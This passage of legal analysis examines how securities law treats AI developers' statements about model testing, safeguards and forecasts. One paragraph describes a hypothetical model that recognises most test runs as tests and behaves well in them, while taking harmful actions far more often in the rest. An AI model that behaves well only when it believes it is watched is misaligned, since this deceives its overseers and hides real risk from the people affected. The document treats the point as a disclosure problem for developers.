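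In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics, Inc.* (2018), the Ninth Circuit found Orexigen's caveats about its early trial result too weak to end the case, though it allowed that a jury might find them sufficient. The court distinguished between telling investors that data might change and telling them that the data are likely to change. By late March, the trial was half complete and the heart benefit had disappeared. In May, Orexigen still told investors that new data "may be inconsistent" with the early result. As in *Alphabet*, the company described something that had already happened as a possibility.

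The ruling also required Orexigen to give full information only on the subject it had chosen to promote. Publishing the figure broke a confidentiality agreement that protected the trial, but the Ninth Circuit did not require the company to admit this in the 8-K, because the company had never claimed to have permission to publish. Winning the argument that a statement was misleading doesn't guarantee damages. When the case returned to the trial court, the investors had difficulty linking the March filing to a later fall in the share price, according to the law firm Goodwin.

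The best precedent for a developer is *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. When Sanofi bought the biotechnology company Genzyme in 2011, it gave Genzyme's shareholders rights that would pay out if Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, won U.S. approval by the end of March 2014. Patients in the trials knew which drug they were taking. The FDA repeatedly told the company that it was concerned about this, but left open the possibility that a very large benefit might outweigh the flaw. Sanofi predicted approval and did not disclose these exchanges. The rights lost more than 60 percent of their value when the FDA published its criticism in November 2013. The agency rejected the drug the next month and approved it a year later, too late for the rights to pay out.

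The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit against Sanofi. The trial design was public, and sophisticated investors know that regulators and drug companies argue about design throughout the process, so Sanofi's optimism did not imply that the FDA had no doubts.

Arena concealed an adverse finding from the type of study it had praised, whereas Sanofi concealed a regulator's opinion of a weakness that anyone could see. By analogy, a developer that publicly describes its test methods can probably withhold an evaluator's doubts about them. It can't safely report four reassuring scores out of five and omit the fifth, but it doesn't have to report every score as it comes in. In a 2022 case against Twitter, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company could describe its plans for an advertising product without disclosing a software bug, because it had told investors that the product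 was "not there yet".

### Opinions about safeguards

Many sentences about AI safety begin with "we believe". The main authority on such sentences is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers, and investors brought a Section 11 claim.

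The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company is liable if it doesn't hold the opinion it states, and it can also be liable for a false fact within the opinion. For example, "We believe our safeguards are adequate because they blocked every attack we tried" is untrue if one attack got through, even if the company sincerely believes its safeguards are adequate.

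An opinion with a weak basis is a more difficult problem. A reasonable investor expects a company that offers an opinion to have looked into the matter. The Court gave the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. The statement would also mislead if the company knew that the federal government took the opposite view, but not merely because one junior lawyer disagreed, since investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion.

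"We believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that the developer did some testing of the safeguards. How much testing it implies is unclear, because under *Omnicare* judges should consider industry customs, and AI evaluation has few settled ones. A developer's published policy may help answer the question. If the policy promises that outside experts will attack the safeguards before each release, investors can fairly assume that they did. A developer that skipped this step would have trouble defending the statement even if the safeguards later worked.

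Investors must also identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which the Court called "no small task". System cards make this easier because they describe how the developer tested its safeguards and sometimes what went wrong.

### General praise and specific claims

Courts usually dismiss claims over a company's vague praise of itself, which they call puffery, because they assume investors discount it. In *Alphabet*, the investors also objected to Pichai's remark that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program" and to other executives' statements about the company's commitment to users. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claims over these statements even though the executives allegedly knew about the bug. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would almost certainly count as puffery in an AI developer's filing.

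A company takes on more legal risk when it backs up praise of itself with figures. Massey Energy, a coal company, described safety as a priority and reported a low rate of injuries that kept miners off work. In April 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Investors alleged that the true injury rate was much higher than Massey had reported. In 2012, a federal judge refused to dismiss their suit, which later settled for $265 million. AI developers give investors more such figures than most companies do, because they usually publish test scores when they launch a model.

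Two companies that sell AI products have faced investor suits over safety claims. Evolv Technologies makes scanners that screen people for weapons at schools and stadiums. BBC News reported in 2022 that the scanners had missed 42 percent of large knives in one set of tests, and that the public version of the test report left this out. Investors sued in 2024, alleging that Evolv had exaggerated what its scanners could detect. That November, Evolv settled a separate case with the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates advertising. The settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about its scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts. The alleged omission closely resembles Arena's, because the failures stayed in a private document while the public read about the successes.

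Tesla's investors have had less success with a lawsuit they filed in 2023, after the company recalled more than 362,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" software could cause crashes. The complaint covered four years of statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about the safety of the technology and how soon it would drive without help. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the complaint but allowed the investors to amend it. The judge found that they had not shown that the statements were false when Tesla made them, or that Musk knew they were. Some of the statements were also predictions, which the law protects separately.

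The suits differ partly because of the evidence. Evolv's critics could point to a specific test and its failure rate. Tesla's investors had a recall and a series of accidents, which show that the software was imperfect but don't directly contradict a claim that it is safer than a human driver. To contradict that claim, they would need crash rates for comparable roads and drivers. Likewise, an investor who thinks a developer has overstated a model's safety will have a much stronger case with a withheld test result than with examples of the model behaving badly.

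### Sample sentences

The next table applies the rulings to sentences a developer might put in a filing. The last column estimates how a court in California would rule on the company's motion to dismiss a fraud suit, assuming the omitted fact is material and the executives knew it.

| Sentence in the filing | What the developer left out | Closest case | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our models could reach outside systems during testing" | One already has | *Alphabet* | Case continues |
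| "Early results are below our threshold but may change" | The testers expect the final score to be above it | *Orexigen* | Case continues |
| "We believe our safeguards are adequate" | An outside tester bypassed them in two days, and they have not changed since | *Omnicare* | Case probably continues |
| "We expect to meet our safety requirements before launch" | A government tester has doubts about a published test method | *Sanofi* | Probably dismissed |
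| "We are deeply committed to safety" | The company halved its testing time | *Alphabet* | Dismissed as puffery |

The statement "Our tests found no dangerous capability" is harder to judge because its meaning depends so much on the tests. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of success on any attempt at a hacking task. If testers give it one attempt at each of ten tasks, it will fail all ten about 60 percent of the time, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. With 20 attempts at each task, the chance that it never succeeds is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500. The developer could truthfully report that it found nothing, when the main reason is that it tried each task only once.

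Investors would argue that the sentence implies a serious effort at elicitation. They would face the same obstacle as the investors who sued Nektar Therapeutics, a drug company whose early cancer study looked better than a larger one that followed. According to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit panel rejects claim that Nektar Therapeutics misled investors* (2022), the disappointing second study did not make the company's earlier praise for the first one false or misleading. The Nektar investors also complained that an outlier distorted the early data, but they did not show what the results would have been without it. Investors alleging weak elicitation would similarly need evidence of what better testing would have found, such as a higher score from an outside evaluator or an internal rerun.

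Proving intent would be difficult too. In March 2017, a Facebook spokesman told a reporter that the company's investigation of Cambridge Analytica "has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing", which is very close to "our tests found no dangerous capability". The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claim over that statement because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter, and in 2026 the Northern District of California refused to let them revive it. Under Section 11, the developer could not rely on its good faith, although investors would still have to show that the sentence was misleading. The developer could avoid most of the risk by writing instead that the model completed none of ten tasks in one attempt each.

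If the developer ran three biological tests and one was positive, "Our tests found no dangerous capability" would be false. A careful drafter might instead write that the model stayed below the threshold on written questions and planning exercises, without mentioning the trial in which novices did better with the model's help. That sentence would be accurate but misleading, for the same reason as Arena's reference to its animal studies. The omission would be worse because the trial is closer to real misuse than a written exam.

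The developer might honestly believe that the positive result was a false alarm. If each of three independent tests has a 5 percent false positive rate, at least one will give a false positive about 14 percent of the time. The developer could explain this in the filing next to the result, but it is a poor reason to omit the result. A broader statement, such as "we judge the overall risk to be low", would be safer under *Omnicare*, because one contrary test doesn't necessarily undermine an opinion that takes all the evidence into account.

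Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can also make a statement misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its model took harmful actions in 2 percent of test runs, but its staff have found that the model recognised 90 percent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those. The rate of harmful actions in the remaining runs was therefore 20 percent. Those runs probably resemble ordinary use much more closely than the rest, so the 2 percent figure gives investors the wrong impression.

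Staff rarely have such clear evidence. A model may recognize a test without writing anything that reveals it, and its behavior may be the same whether or not it recognizes the test. If the developer only suspects a problem, a plain warning that the model may have recognized some tests is probably enough. Once transcripts show that the model did recognize tests and that its behavior changed, it is misleading to say only that it "may" have recognized them.

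### Candor and contradiction

Companies that write frankly about danger worry that plaintiffs will quote them. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) described the problem in September, about seven weeks before Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10 percent within the decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. State of AI argued that similar language in the prospectus would give every plaintiff's lawyer a filed admission to quote, while milder language would contradict what a senior employee had already said publicly.

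In a securities suit, understating a danger is usually riskier for a company than overstating it. Investors sue because a company hid something, and a blunt warning makes that harder to argue. An admission of danger is more useful to someone injured by the technology who wants to prove that the company foresaw the harm. It could also drive away customers or invite regulation. Those are real reasons for a company to say less, but they have little to do with the accuracy of its filings.

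Being candid about AI in general doesn't protect a company that fails to disclose a particular result. If Anthropic had known of an undisclosed positive weapons test, the warning about existential risk in its prospectus would probably have helped it no more than Facebook's admission about past hacking helped Facebook. Publishing test results also carries more risk of a mistake than publishing only a warning, because each result gives plaintiffs another statement to check.

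Disagreement among staff doesn't automatically make a filing misleading either. Under *Omnicare*, a company can hold an opinion that some of its employees reject, though dissent from the head of alignment science is harder to dismiss than dissent from a junior employee. Hubinger's comments were also public before anyone bought shares in the offering, so Anthropic could argue that investors had already taken them into account. A private memo making the same points to the chief executive would be a greater legal risk for Anthropic, because investors would not have seen it and, like the Google+ memo, it would help to prove what the company's leaders knew.

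Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low, and cited Anthropic's risk report. A prospectus that rated current models as low-risk and warned seriously about later ones would not have contradicted him. The low rating is an opinion about existing models, and investors can test that opinion against the evaluations it was based on. His 10 percent estimate is a prediction, and companies have more legal protection for predictions.

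## The safe harbor for forward-looking statements

In the early 1990s, a company that missed a published forecast could expect a lawsuit as soon as its shares fell. Companies complained that this discouraged them from publishing forecasts. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which includes a safe harbor, a rule that shields certain statements from liability if they meet set conditions. Investors can't recover damages over a protected forecast, even if it turns out to be wrong.

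Hubinger's 10 percent estimate would not have qualified for the safe harbor, which covers only companies that already report to the SEC and only certain forecasts, mainly about a company's finances and plans. Anthropic was not reporting to the SEC in September. But the safe harbor will apply to much of what Anthropic tells investors from now on, including predictions about when its models will be ready for sale.

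### How a court applies it

A court first checks who made the statement. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* covers a reporting company, its directors and employees when they speak for it, underwriters using its information, and outside reviewers it has hired to speak on its behalf.

The court then decides whether the statement is forward-looking. The definition includes projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations (including plans for products), and the assumptions behind any of these.

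A claim over a forward-looking statement fails if the company identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the forecast wrong. Otherwise, investors still have to prove that an executive officer who made or approved the statement actually knew it was false or misleading. Recklessness, which is enough for most claims under Rule 10b-5, is not enough.

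Suppose a developer's annual report predicts that its next model will go on sale in June, while its testers think a biology test will probably force a delay until September. A specific warning that this test could postpone the release would probably protect the forecast. If the report warns only that "our products may face delays", investors can still pursue a claim, but they must show that an executive who approved the forecast knew June was unrealistic. An email from the head of testing to the chief executive might prove this, but doubts that the head of testing kept private probably would not.

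A company needs to pass only one of these tests, as Paul Weiss (2010) explained in an article on *Slayton v. American Express*, the Second Circuit's first ruling on the safe harbor. Read literally, the rule protects even a forecast that the chief executive knows is false, provided the warnings are good enough. Courts narrow this protection by refusing to treat a warning as meaningful when it hides what the company already knows.

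Spoken forecasts have slightly different conditions. The speaker must say that the statement is forward-looking and that results may differ, and direct listeners to a written document with the full warnings.

### What it leaves out

A test score is outside the safe harbor because it reports a past result. It doesn't become a forecast even if investors care about it only for what it suggests about a future release.

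The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so it does not protect any of the forecasts in Anthropic's first prospectus, including the November warning about accelerated AI research. It does not limit SEC enforcement actions either, because it applies only to private lawsuits.

Under the U.S. Code, if a court or agency order bars a company from future securities fraud, the company loses the safe harbor for three years for statements about its business, unless the SEC makes an exception. If a developer accepted such an order to settle a case over one test result, all its sales forecasts could become easier to challenge in court.

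These rules give outside evaluators little protection. The definition of a forward-looking statement covers a hired reviewer's report only to the extent that the report assesses a forecast the company has made. An evaluator could qualify if it was hired to judge whether a developer's forecast of a June release was realistic, but not if it reported that a model had failed every hacking task.

For a first prospectus, the main defense is "bespeaks caution", an older, judge-made doctrine. It holds that specific warnings next to a forecast can make the forecast immaterial, because no reasonable investor who read both would rely on the forecast alone. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Trims PSLRA Safe Harbor's Protection for Forward-Looking Statements* describes the 1995 safe harbor as a codification of this doctrine.

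The best-known case is *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993). Investors bought $675 million of bonds to finance the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The issuer said in the prospectus that it believed the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. The casino earned too little, but the issuer had also warned in the prospectus that the casino was unfinished, had no operating history and would be unusually large for its market. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the dismissal of the suit because those warnings dealt directly with the forecast.

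The doctrine has no equivalent of the actual-knowledge test. If the warnings in a first prospectus are too general, the company can't win simply because investors failed to prove what its executives knew. *Omnicare* may still protect a sincere expectation, and Rule 175, an SEC rule from 1979, protects forecasts in filed documents if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) cautions that the available defenses "are not always interchangeable".

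### Five sentences about testing

The next table shows whether the safe harbor would cover each of five sentences that a developer might write in an annual report. The safe harbor would cover none of them in a first prospectus.

| Sentence | What kind of statement it is | Covered in an annual report? |
|---|---|---|
| "The model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks" | Past fact | No |
| "We expect our next model to cross the threshold within a year" | Forecast | Probably |
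| "We will pause if it does" | Plan | Yes, unless the warnings are inadequate and an executive knows it is untrue |
| "Our safeguards are sufficient" | Present fact or opinion | No |
| "Our tests may miss dangerous capabilities" | Warning about a present limitation | Doubtful |

The second sentence is a forecast in the ordinary sense, but it contains no financial projection, so the developer would have to argue that it concerns plans for a product or is an assumption behind a sales forecast. Both arguments are reasonable, since developers plan releases around their thresholds. The sentence also implies that no existing model has crossed the threshold. If internal tests showed that one had, investors could sue over that implication because it is about the present.

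The promise to pause is a clearer case because the definition of a forward-looking statement expressly includes management's plans. If executives had already decided to continue anyway, they would have known the promise was false. If they meant it in March and changed their minds in June, the March statement would still qualify.

Adding "we believe" to the fourth sentence would not make it forward-looking. The developer would have the protection that *Omnicare* gives to sincere opinions, but not the safe harbor. But "We are on track to have sufficient safeguards by launch" would probably qualify for the safe harbor, because in *Wochos v. Tesla* the Ninth Circuit treated a bare statement that a company was "on track" to meet a target as a restatement of the target. An investor would learn little from it about the developer's current safeguards.

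The last sentence could serve as cautionary language for the other forecasts in the report, but it also describes how good the tests are now. As in *Alphabet*, it is especially risky if the event it warns about has already happened, which here would mean that testers have found a dangerous capability that the tests missed. In *Construction Laborers Pension Trust of Greater St. Louis v. Funko Inc*, Mendoza (2026), writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that the safe harbor does not cover what a risk warning implies about the present. Funko, a toy company, had warned about excess inventory while its warehouse was allegedly overflowing.

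Investors making this argument need to show only the ordinary level of scienter, not actual knowledge. WLF (2026), a legal group that had filed a brief criticising the Ninth Circuit's Funko ruling, complained that the ruling misapplied the safe harbor and put the circuit in conflict with other courts. The ruling still protected ordinary predictions, and Davis Polk noted that it applied the safe harbor to Funko's optimistic statements about its future distribution capabilities.

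### Forecasts built on facts

Companies often support a forecast with a fact. Quality Systems, which sold software for medical records, told investors in 2011 and 2012 that its earnings per share would grow by roughly 30 percent. Its executives pointed to the "pipeline" of likely sales, which the chief executive said "continues to build to record levels". According to the investors' complaint, the executives had live sales data showing that the market was nearly saturated. The chief executive sold 87 percent of his shares in February 2012. That July the company reported a 19 percent fall in quarterly earnings per share, and its shares dropped by about a third.

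A trial judge dismissed *In re Quality Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, relying partly on the safe harbor, but the Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal (Fletcher, 2017). The court separated each mixed statement into its forecasts and its claims about the present or past. The safe harbor did not cover the descriptions of the company's sales pipeline, because they concerned the present. Five other federal appeals courts had already reached the same conclusion about mixed statements.

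The ruling also weakened the protection for the forecasts themselves. Fletcher reasoned that a company that supports a forecast with a false fact can almost never give an adequate warning without admitting that the fact is false. The company's 372-word slide of cautions listed risks such as longer sales cycles, but not the risk that the company's account of current sales might be untrue. The court found the same slide adequate for two forecasts that the executives had made without describing the pipeline.

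Under the ruling, it would be legally risky for an AI developer to say "We expect to launch in June, because the model stayed below our threshold in every test" if the model had crossed the threshold in even one test. Saying only "We expect to launch in June", with a decent list of risks, would be much safer because it gives investors a date without a reason they can check.

Quality Systems (2018) asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagreed about the safe harbor and that Congress had meant to give companies "breathing room" for forecasts. Perkins Coie (2017) advised companies to separate forecasts from historical facts or, at least, to keep the two out of the same sentence.

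### Warnings that don't change

A warning can also lose its value when a company keeps repeating it without updating it. Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast in November 2001 that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" in 2002. In March 2002 a sterility failure forced it to destroy several batches of a major product, at a cost of more than $10 million. It had also closed plants that, according to investors, were its cheapest source of dialysis products. Baxter repeated its forecasts and warnings unchanged. When it reported disappointing results in July, its shares fell from $43 to $32.

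Baxter's warnings listed many risks, including "results of product testing". But Easterbrook (2004), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, let the case continue. A company doesn't have to predict what will go wrong, but it does have to identify the main risks it faces when it makes the forecast. The court could not tell whether Baxter had done so without seeing internal documents, which the investors could not yet demand.

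Easterbrook criticized the statute, saying that its requirement of meaningful warnings "is not itself meaningful". He thought investors would benefit from seeing a company's own range of likely outcomes. An AI developer could, for example, publish its estimated chance that a model will need three more months of safety work. Easterbrook did not think the law required that much detail, partly because a company's assumptions can be more useful to its rivals than to its shareholders. Details of AI tests might also help someone misuse the model.

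American Express had the same problem as Baxter but won its case. In early 2001 it lost $182 million on high-yield bonds, according to Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010). It told investors that it expected much smaller losses for the rest of the year, then took an $826 million charge in July. SEC Actions' *Meaningful Cautionary Language Under the PSLRA* reports that the Second Circuit rejected the company's warnings as boilerplate, noting that their wording had not changed after managers learned of new trouble. The investors still lost because they had not adequately alleged that anyone knew the forecast was false.

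Under these cases, a developer that wants secure protection for a projected launch date has to update its warnings when a particular test goes badly, and investors learn something about the result from a specific warning. But after *Slayton*, a developer that doesn't update them can still escape liability if investors can't prove what its executives knew.

### Why a forecast is safer than a measurement

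A company takes different risks when it reports a score than when it makes a prediction. The table shows what investors or the SEC must prove about the company's state of mind in each case.

| Where the statement appears | A test score | A forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Annual or quarterly report, private Rule 10b-5 suit | Intent or recklessness | Actual knowledge, and adequate warnings defeat the claim anyway |
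| Registration statement for a later share sale, Section 11 suit | Nothing | Actual knowledge, and adequate warnings defeat the claim anyway |
| First prospectus, Section 11 suit | Nothing | Usually nothing, but specific warnings can defeat the claim |
| SEC action | Scienter or negligence, depending on the provision | The same |

Suppose a model scores 46 percent on a hacking test, and the company's threshold is 50 percent. In its annual report, the company could disclose the score or say that it expects a future model to reach the threshold. Months later, staff find a bug in the grading script and correct the score to 54 percent. If the company had published the original score, investors would examine how carefully it had checked the script. If it had also sold new shares under a short-form registration statement that incorporated the report, they could sue under Section 11 without proving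 carelessness. The forecast would expose the company to much less risk, because no executive knew at the time that the current model had already crossed the threshold.

A drafter who has to say something about capability risk therefore has a reason to choose the forecast and, after *Quality Systems*, to leave out the score that supports it. This usually leaves investors with less useful information. With the score, they could see how close the model was to the threshold, and other testers could try to reproduce the result. With only the forecast, they can't tell how close it was, because "We expect a future model to reach the threshold" would have been reasonable whether the score was 46 percent or 20.

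Treating a statement as a forecast probably has a modest effect in ordinary reports, where the advantage is mostly that plaintiffs must prove actual knowledge rather than recklessness, and that a court may dismiss the case early. The effect is largest when a company sells additional shares, as AI developers may often do to pay for computing.

Anthropic's prospectus also suggests that the safe harbor isn't the only influence on what companies disclose. The company left out the estimate behind its warning about accelerated research, even though the safe harbor doesn't apply to an initial public offering. It may have had commercial reasons to withhold the number, or may not have trusted it enough to publish it.

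Another drawback of the actual-knowledge test is that it depends on what executive officers knew, so a chief executive who never reads the evaluation reports has a better defense than one who does.

### A law that protected test results

Congress once gave special protection to test results themselves. In the late 1990s, companies were checking whether their software would fail when the year changed from 99 to 00. They also needed to know whether their suppliers' systems would work, but lawyers advised many suppliers to say as little as possible, because a mistaken answer could lead to a lawsuit.

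The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law in October 1998, covered forecasts and statements about test plans, test results, and operational problems and their solutions. Anyone who sued over an inaccurate statement had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the speaker knew it was false, intended to mislead or was reckless. The usual civil standard is lower and requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. A company could also label a statement as a readiness disclosure, which generally stopped opponents from using it in court to prove that what it said was true. The Act covered statements made up to July 2001.

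In securities suits, the act did not protect statements in documents filed with the SEC or in material that accompanied an offer or sale of securities. It also left regulators free to bring their own cases. In August 1998, the SEC issued guidance on what companies should disclose about their Year 2000 problems, and investors could sue over those disclosures under the ordinary rules.

A similar law for AI could protect system cards and the results that developers share with each other, but would leave liability for annual reports and prospectuses unchanged. Shareholders who sue over a system card under Rule 10b-5 already have to prove intent or recklessness, so the main change for them would be the higher standard of proof. Customers and other companies who could otherwise sue over careless statements would lose more.

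The comparison with Year 2000 is also imperfect because that problem had a known date. A false assurance would probably come to light within days of 1 January 2000, whereas a developer that wrongly reports a model as harmless may not be found out for years, if ever. The known date also made a temporary shield from liability sensible, but a shield for AI has no obvious end date.

### The British rules

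The United Kingdom has taken a different approach, which does apply to first offerings. Under its older rules, a company was liable for a negligent error in a prospectus and had to prove that it had been careful. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, thought this might deter companies from including forecasts. For "protected forward-looking statements", investors must now prove that the company was reckless or dishonest, according to Linklaters.

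The FCA's *PRM 8 Protected forward-looking statements* (2026), in force since 19 January, sets strict conditions for protection. The statement must give a figure or describe something that people can confirm by observation or measurement. It must say roughly when the event will happen, and it must be a claim that only later events can prove right or wrong. It must also be information that a reasonable investor would probably use. Most information required in a prospectus doesn't qualify, although profit forecasts and a few other items can.

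The company also has to label the forecast and state its main assumptions specifically, separating those its managers can influence from those they can't. The FCA's *PRM 8.2 Accompanying statement* (2026), amended in July, allows a company that repeats a forecast to print the assumptions once and refer back to them. The prospectus must tell readers that a different liability standard makes these claims harder to win.

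Two of the five sample sentences show how this differs from the American rule. "We expect our next model to cross the threshold within a year" gives a date, but whether it qualifies would depend on how the developer defined the threshold. A threshold of 50 percent on a named test would be easy to measure, but it would be harder to confirm objectively that a model can "significantly help" a novice. "We will pause if it does" gives no date and would probably not qualify.

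So the British prospectus rules give developers a reason to make their forecasts precise, while the American safe harbor protects vague forecasts just as readily. The British protection doesn't cover a score a model has already received, so a company remains liable for reporting one negligently.

| Rule | Can it protect a test result? | Can it protect a first prospectus? | What an investor must prove |
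|---|---|---|---|
| US safe harbor (1995) | No | No | Actual knowledge, if the warnings are inadequate |
| Year 2000 Act (1998, expired) | Yes | No | Knowledge, intent or recklessness, by clear and convincing evidence |
| UK prospectus rules (2026) | No | Yes, for qualifying forecasts | Recklessness or dishonesty |

### Extending the safe harbor to first offerings

The SEC could extend the American safe harbor to initial public offerings (IPOs) without Congress, because the statute lets it make exceptions to the exclusions by rule. It is unclear whether it intends to. In January 2024, however, under its previous chairman, it adopted a definition that excluded special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) from the safe harbor. SPACs are shell companies that raise money and then merge with a private business, which lets the business become listed without an ordinary IPO. Many had promoted these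 mergers with ambitious projections, and some of their lawyers had thought the safe harbor covered those projections.

The SEC's proposals of May 2026 would loosen other rules. WilmerHale (2026) says they aim to make it easier for public companies to sell registered shares. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) says they would also broaden several safe harbors for communications around an offering. These safe harbors address "gun-jumping", which means promoting a share sale before the law allows it. They keep routine publicity from counting as an illegal offer, but they don't excuse false statements. Atkins said that month he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules because companies now communicate very differently, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

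The existing gun-jumping rules favour measurements over forecasts. A private company preparing for an IPO can keep publishing factual information that it regularly gives to customers, which would normally include a system card, but this safe harbor doesn't cover forward-looking information. A developer's lawyers might therefore be comfortable with a test score on its website before the IPO but prefer a forecast in its annual report a year later.

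Supporters of extending the safe harbor to initial public offerings can argue that investors need forecasts most when a company is new to the market and has little public history. Companies going public often discuss their projections with the underwriters' analysts, who pass their own estimates on to large clients, so small investors may be the only ones without forecasts. Opponents can respond that buyers in an initial offering also have the least independent information to test a forecast, and that a company has a strong reason to be optimistic when it sells its shares. If the safe harbor were extended and the company's warnings were inadequate, those buyers would have to prove what an executive actually knew.

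OpenAI would clearly benefit if it lists in 2027. It could predict in its prospectus when its next model would reach the Critical level, with roughly the protection that Alphabet or Microsoft has in an annual report. Astra's 100 percent score on ExploitBench, if OpenAI also reported it there, would have no more protection than it has today.

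## Duties to correct and update after a filing

A developer may rerun a test within weeks of describing the result in an annual report. If the new result is worse, the developer's obligations depend on whether the report was wrong when filed or has only become outdated. Courts broadly agree that a company has a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when made. They disagree about whether it also has a duty to update a statement that was right when made but later became misleading.

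Suppose a developer writes in its annual report on 1 March that no model has exceeded its biological threshold.

| Date | What happens | Status of the 1 March sentence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer files the report | Accurate as far as anyone knows | None |
| 20 March | Better elicitation shows that an existing model was already over the threshold | Wrong from the start | Correct it within a reasonable time |
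| 10 April | A new model crosses the threshold | Out of date | Update it, if the court recognises such a duty |

### Correcting the March report

*Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc* (Kanne, 1995), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, provides the usual definition of the duty to correct. A company has this duty when it makes a statement of past or present fact that it believes is true, then discovers information showing that the statement was untrue when made. Cummins had redesigned its diesel engines to meet new emissions limits. In April 1989 it told investors that the new engines were "coming down on their cost curves", while warranty payments were allegedly running more than 50 percent above those of earlier years. The court let an investor pursue the claim that Cummins should have corrected the statement.

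The discovery of 20 March fits the definition because the model itself has not changed. In *Burlington Coat Factory Securities Litigation* (1997), the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, considered a hypothetical in which managers misread a blurry fax as reporting sales of 100,000 units instead of 10,000. They publish a forecast based on the wrong number, then receive the right one by mail a few weeks later. The court thought they would probably have to publish a correction, even though the mistake was honest and the statement was a forecast. By the same reasoning, a developer that predicts a June launch because of a faulty grading script may have to correct the prediction once it finds the fault.

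The developer could argue that its case differs from the fax case. The fax contained the right number all along, but no higher score existed on 1 March because the new elicitation method had not been developed. On this view, "no model has exceeded our threshold" describes what the tests had found and is still true. The argument is fairly good if the threshold is a score on a named test. It is weaker if the threshold is an ability, such as being able to "significantly help" a novice, because the model had that ability on 1 March whether or not anyone had measured it.

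An investor who bought shares on 10 March would have no Rule 10b-5 claim, since the developer believed what it had written, but someone who bought in June, after the developer had kept quiet about the finding for more than two months, would have a much stronger claim.

Courts have not fixed a deadline for corrections. Yahoo learned at the end of March 2011 that Alibaba, a Chinese company in which it held a large stake, no longer owned the payments business Alipay. It told investors on 10 May, about six weeks later. In *PTF for Operating Engineers v. Yahoo! Inc* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that even if Yahoo had a duty to correct its earlier statements, it had made the disclosure within a reasonable time. A developer would also need time to repeat a surprising test and rule out a grading error, but it would have trouble explaining a delay of several months.

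A company that issues a correction may not have to say when it discovered the problem. In September 1997 American Home Products withdrew two diet drugs after the FDA told it that 92 of 291 users in a survey had heart-valve abnormalities. Its shares fell then, and fell again when newspapers reported that it had known of possible valve damage since at least March. In *Oran v. Stafford* (2000), Judge Alito wrote for the Third Circuit that the company had no duty to correct or update anything about when it learned of the problem, because it had never made a statement about that. A developer could similarly report in May that better elicitation had revealed a capability without saying that it found out on 20 March, but it could not safely write that it had "just" found out.

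### Updating after the April model

The new model of 10 April does not make the March sentence false. Kanne reasoned that no duty to update a historical statement "can logically exist", because such a statement covers only the time when the company made it. Even the courts that accept a duty to update limit it to statements about the future. The disagreement over this duty would therefore matter more if the developer had added a promise, such as "We will keep every model below the threshold until our new safeguards are ready."

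The First Circuit considered whether companies have a duty to update in a case about Polavision, Polaroid's instant movie camera. In early November 1978, Polaroid reported that "substantial expenses" on Polavision were reducing its earnings. It halted production later that month but didn't tell investors more about the product's troubles until February, when its shares fell by about 20 percent. A jury found for the investors. Aldrich (1990), writing for the full court in *Backman v. Polaroid Corporation*, overturned the verdict because Polaroid's remark about expenses had been accurate and remained so. He allowed for a duty to update in "special circumstances", where a statement is clearly about the future and people can be expected to rely on it. But he worried about how long such a duty would last, and that companies might respond by disclosing less.

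Judge Newman wrote for the Second Circuit in *In re Time Warner Inc. Securities Litigation* (1993) that later events can create a duty to update opinions and projections. Time Warner had more than $10 billion of debt and had publicly sought "strategic partners" to help pay it off. The court found no duty to report that the talks were going badly, because no named official had said that deals were likely or given a date for them. But it let investors pursue a claim that Time Warner had promoted partnerships while concealing that it was also considering selling new shares, which would dilute existing holders. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it announced that it would build better safeguards to meet a threshold's requirements without disclosing that its executives were seriously considering changing the threshold.

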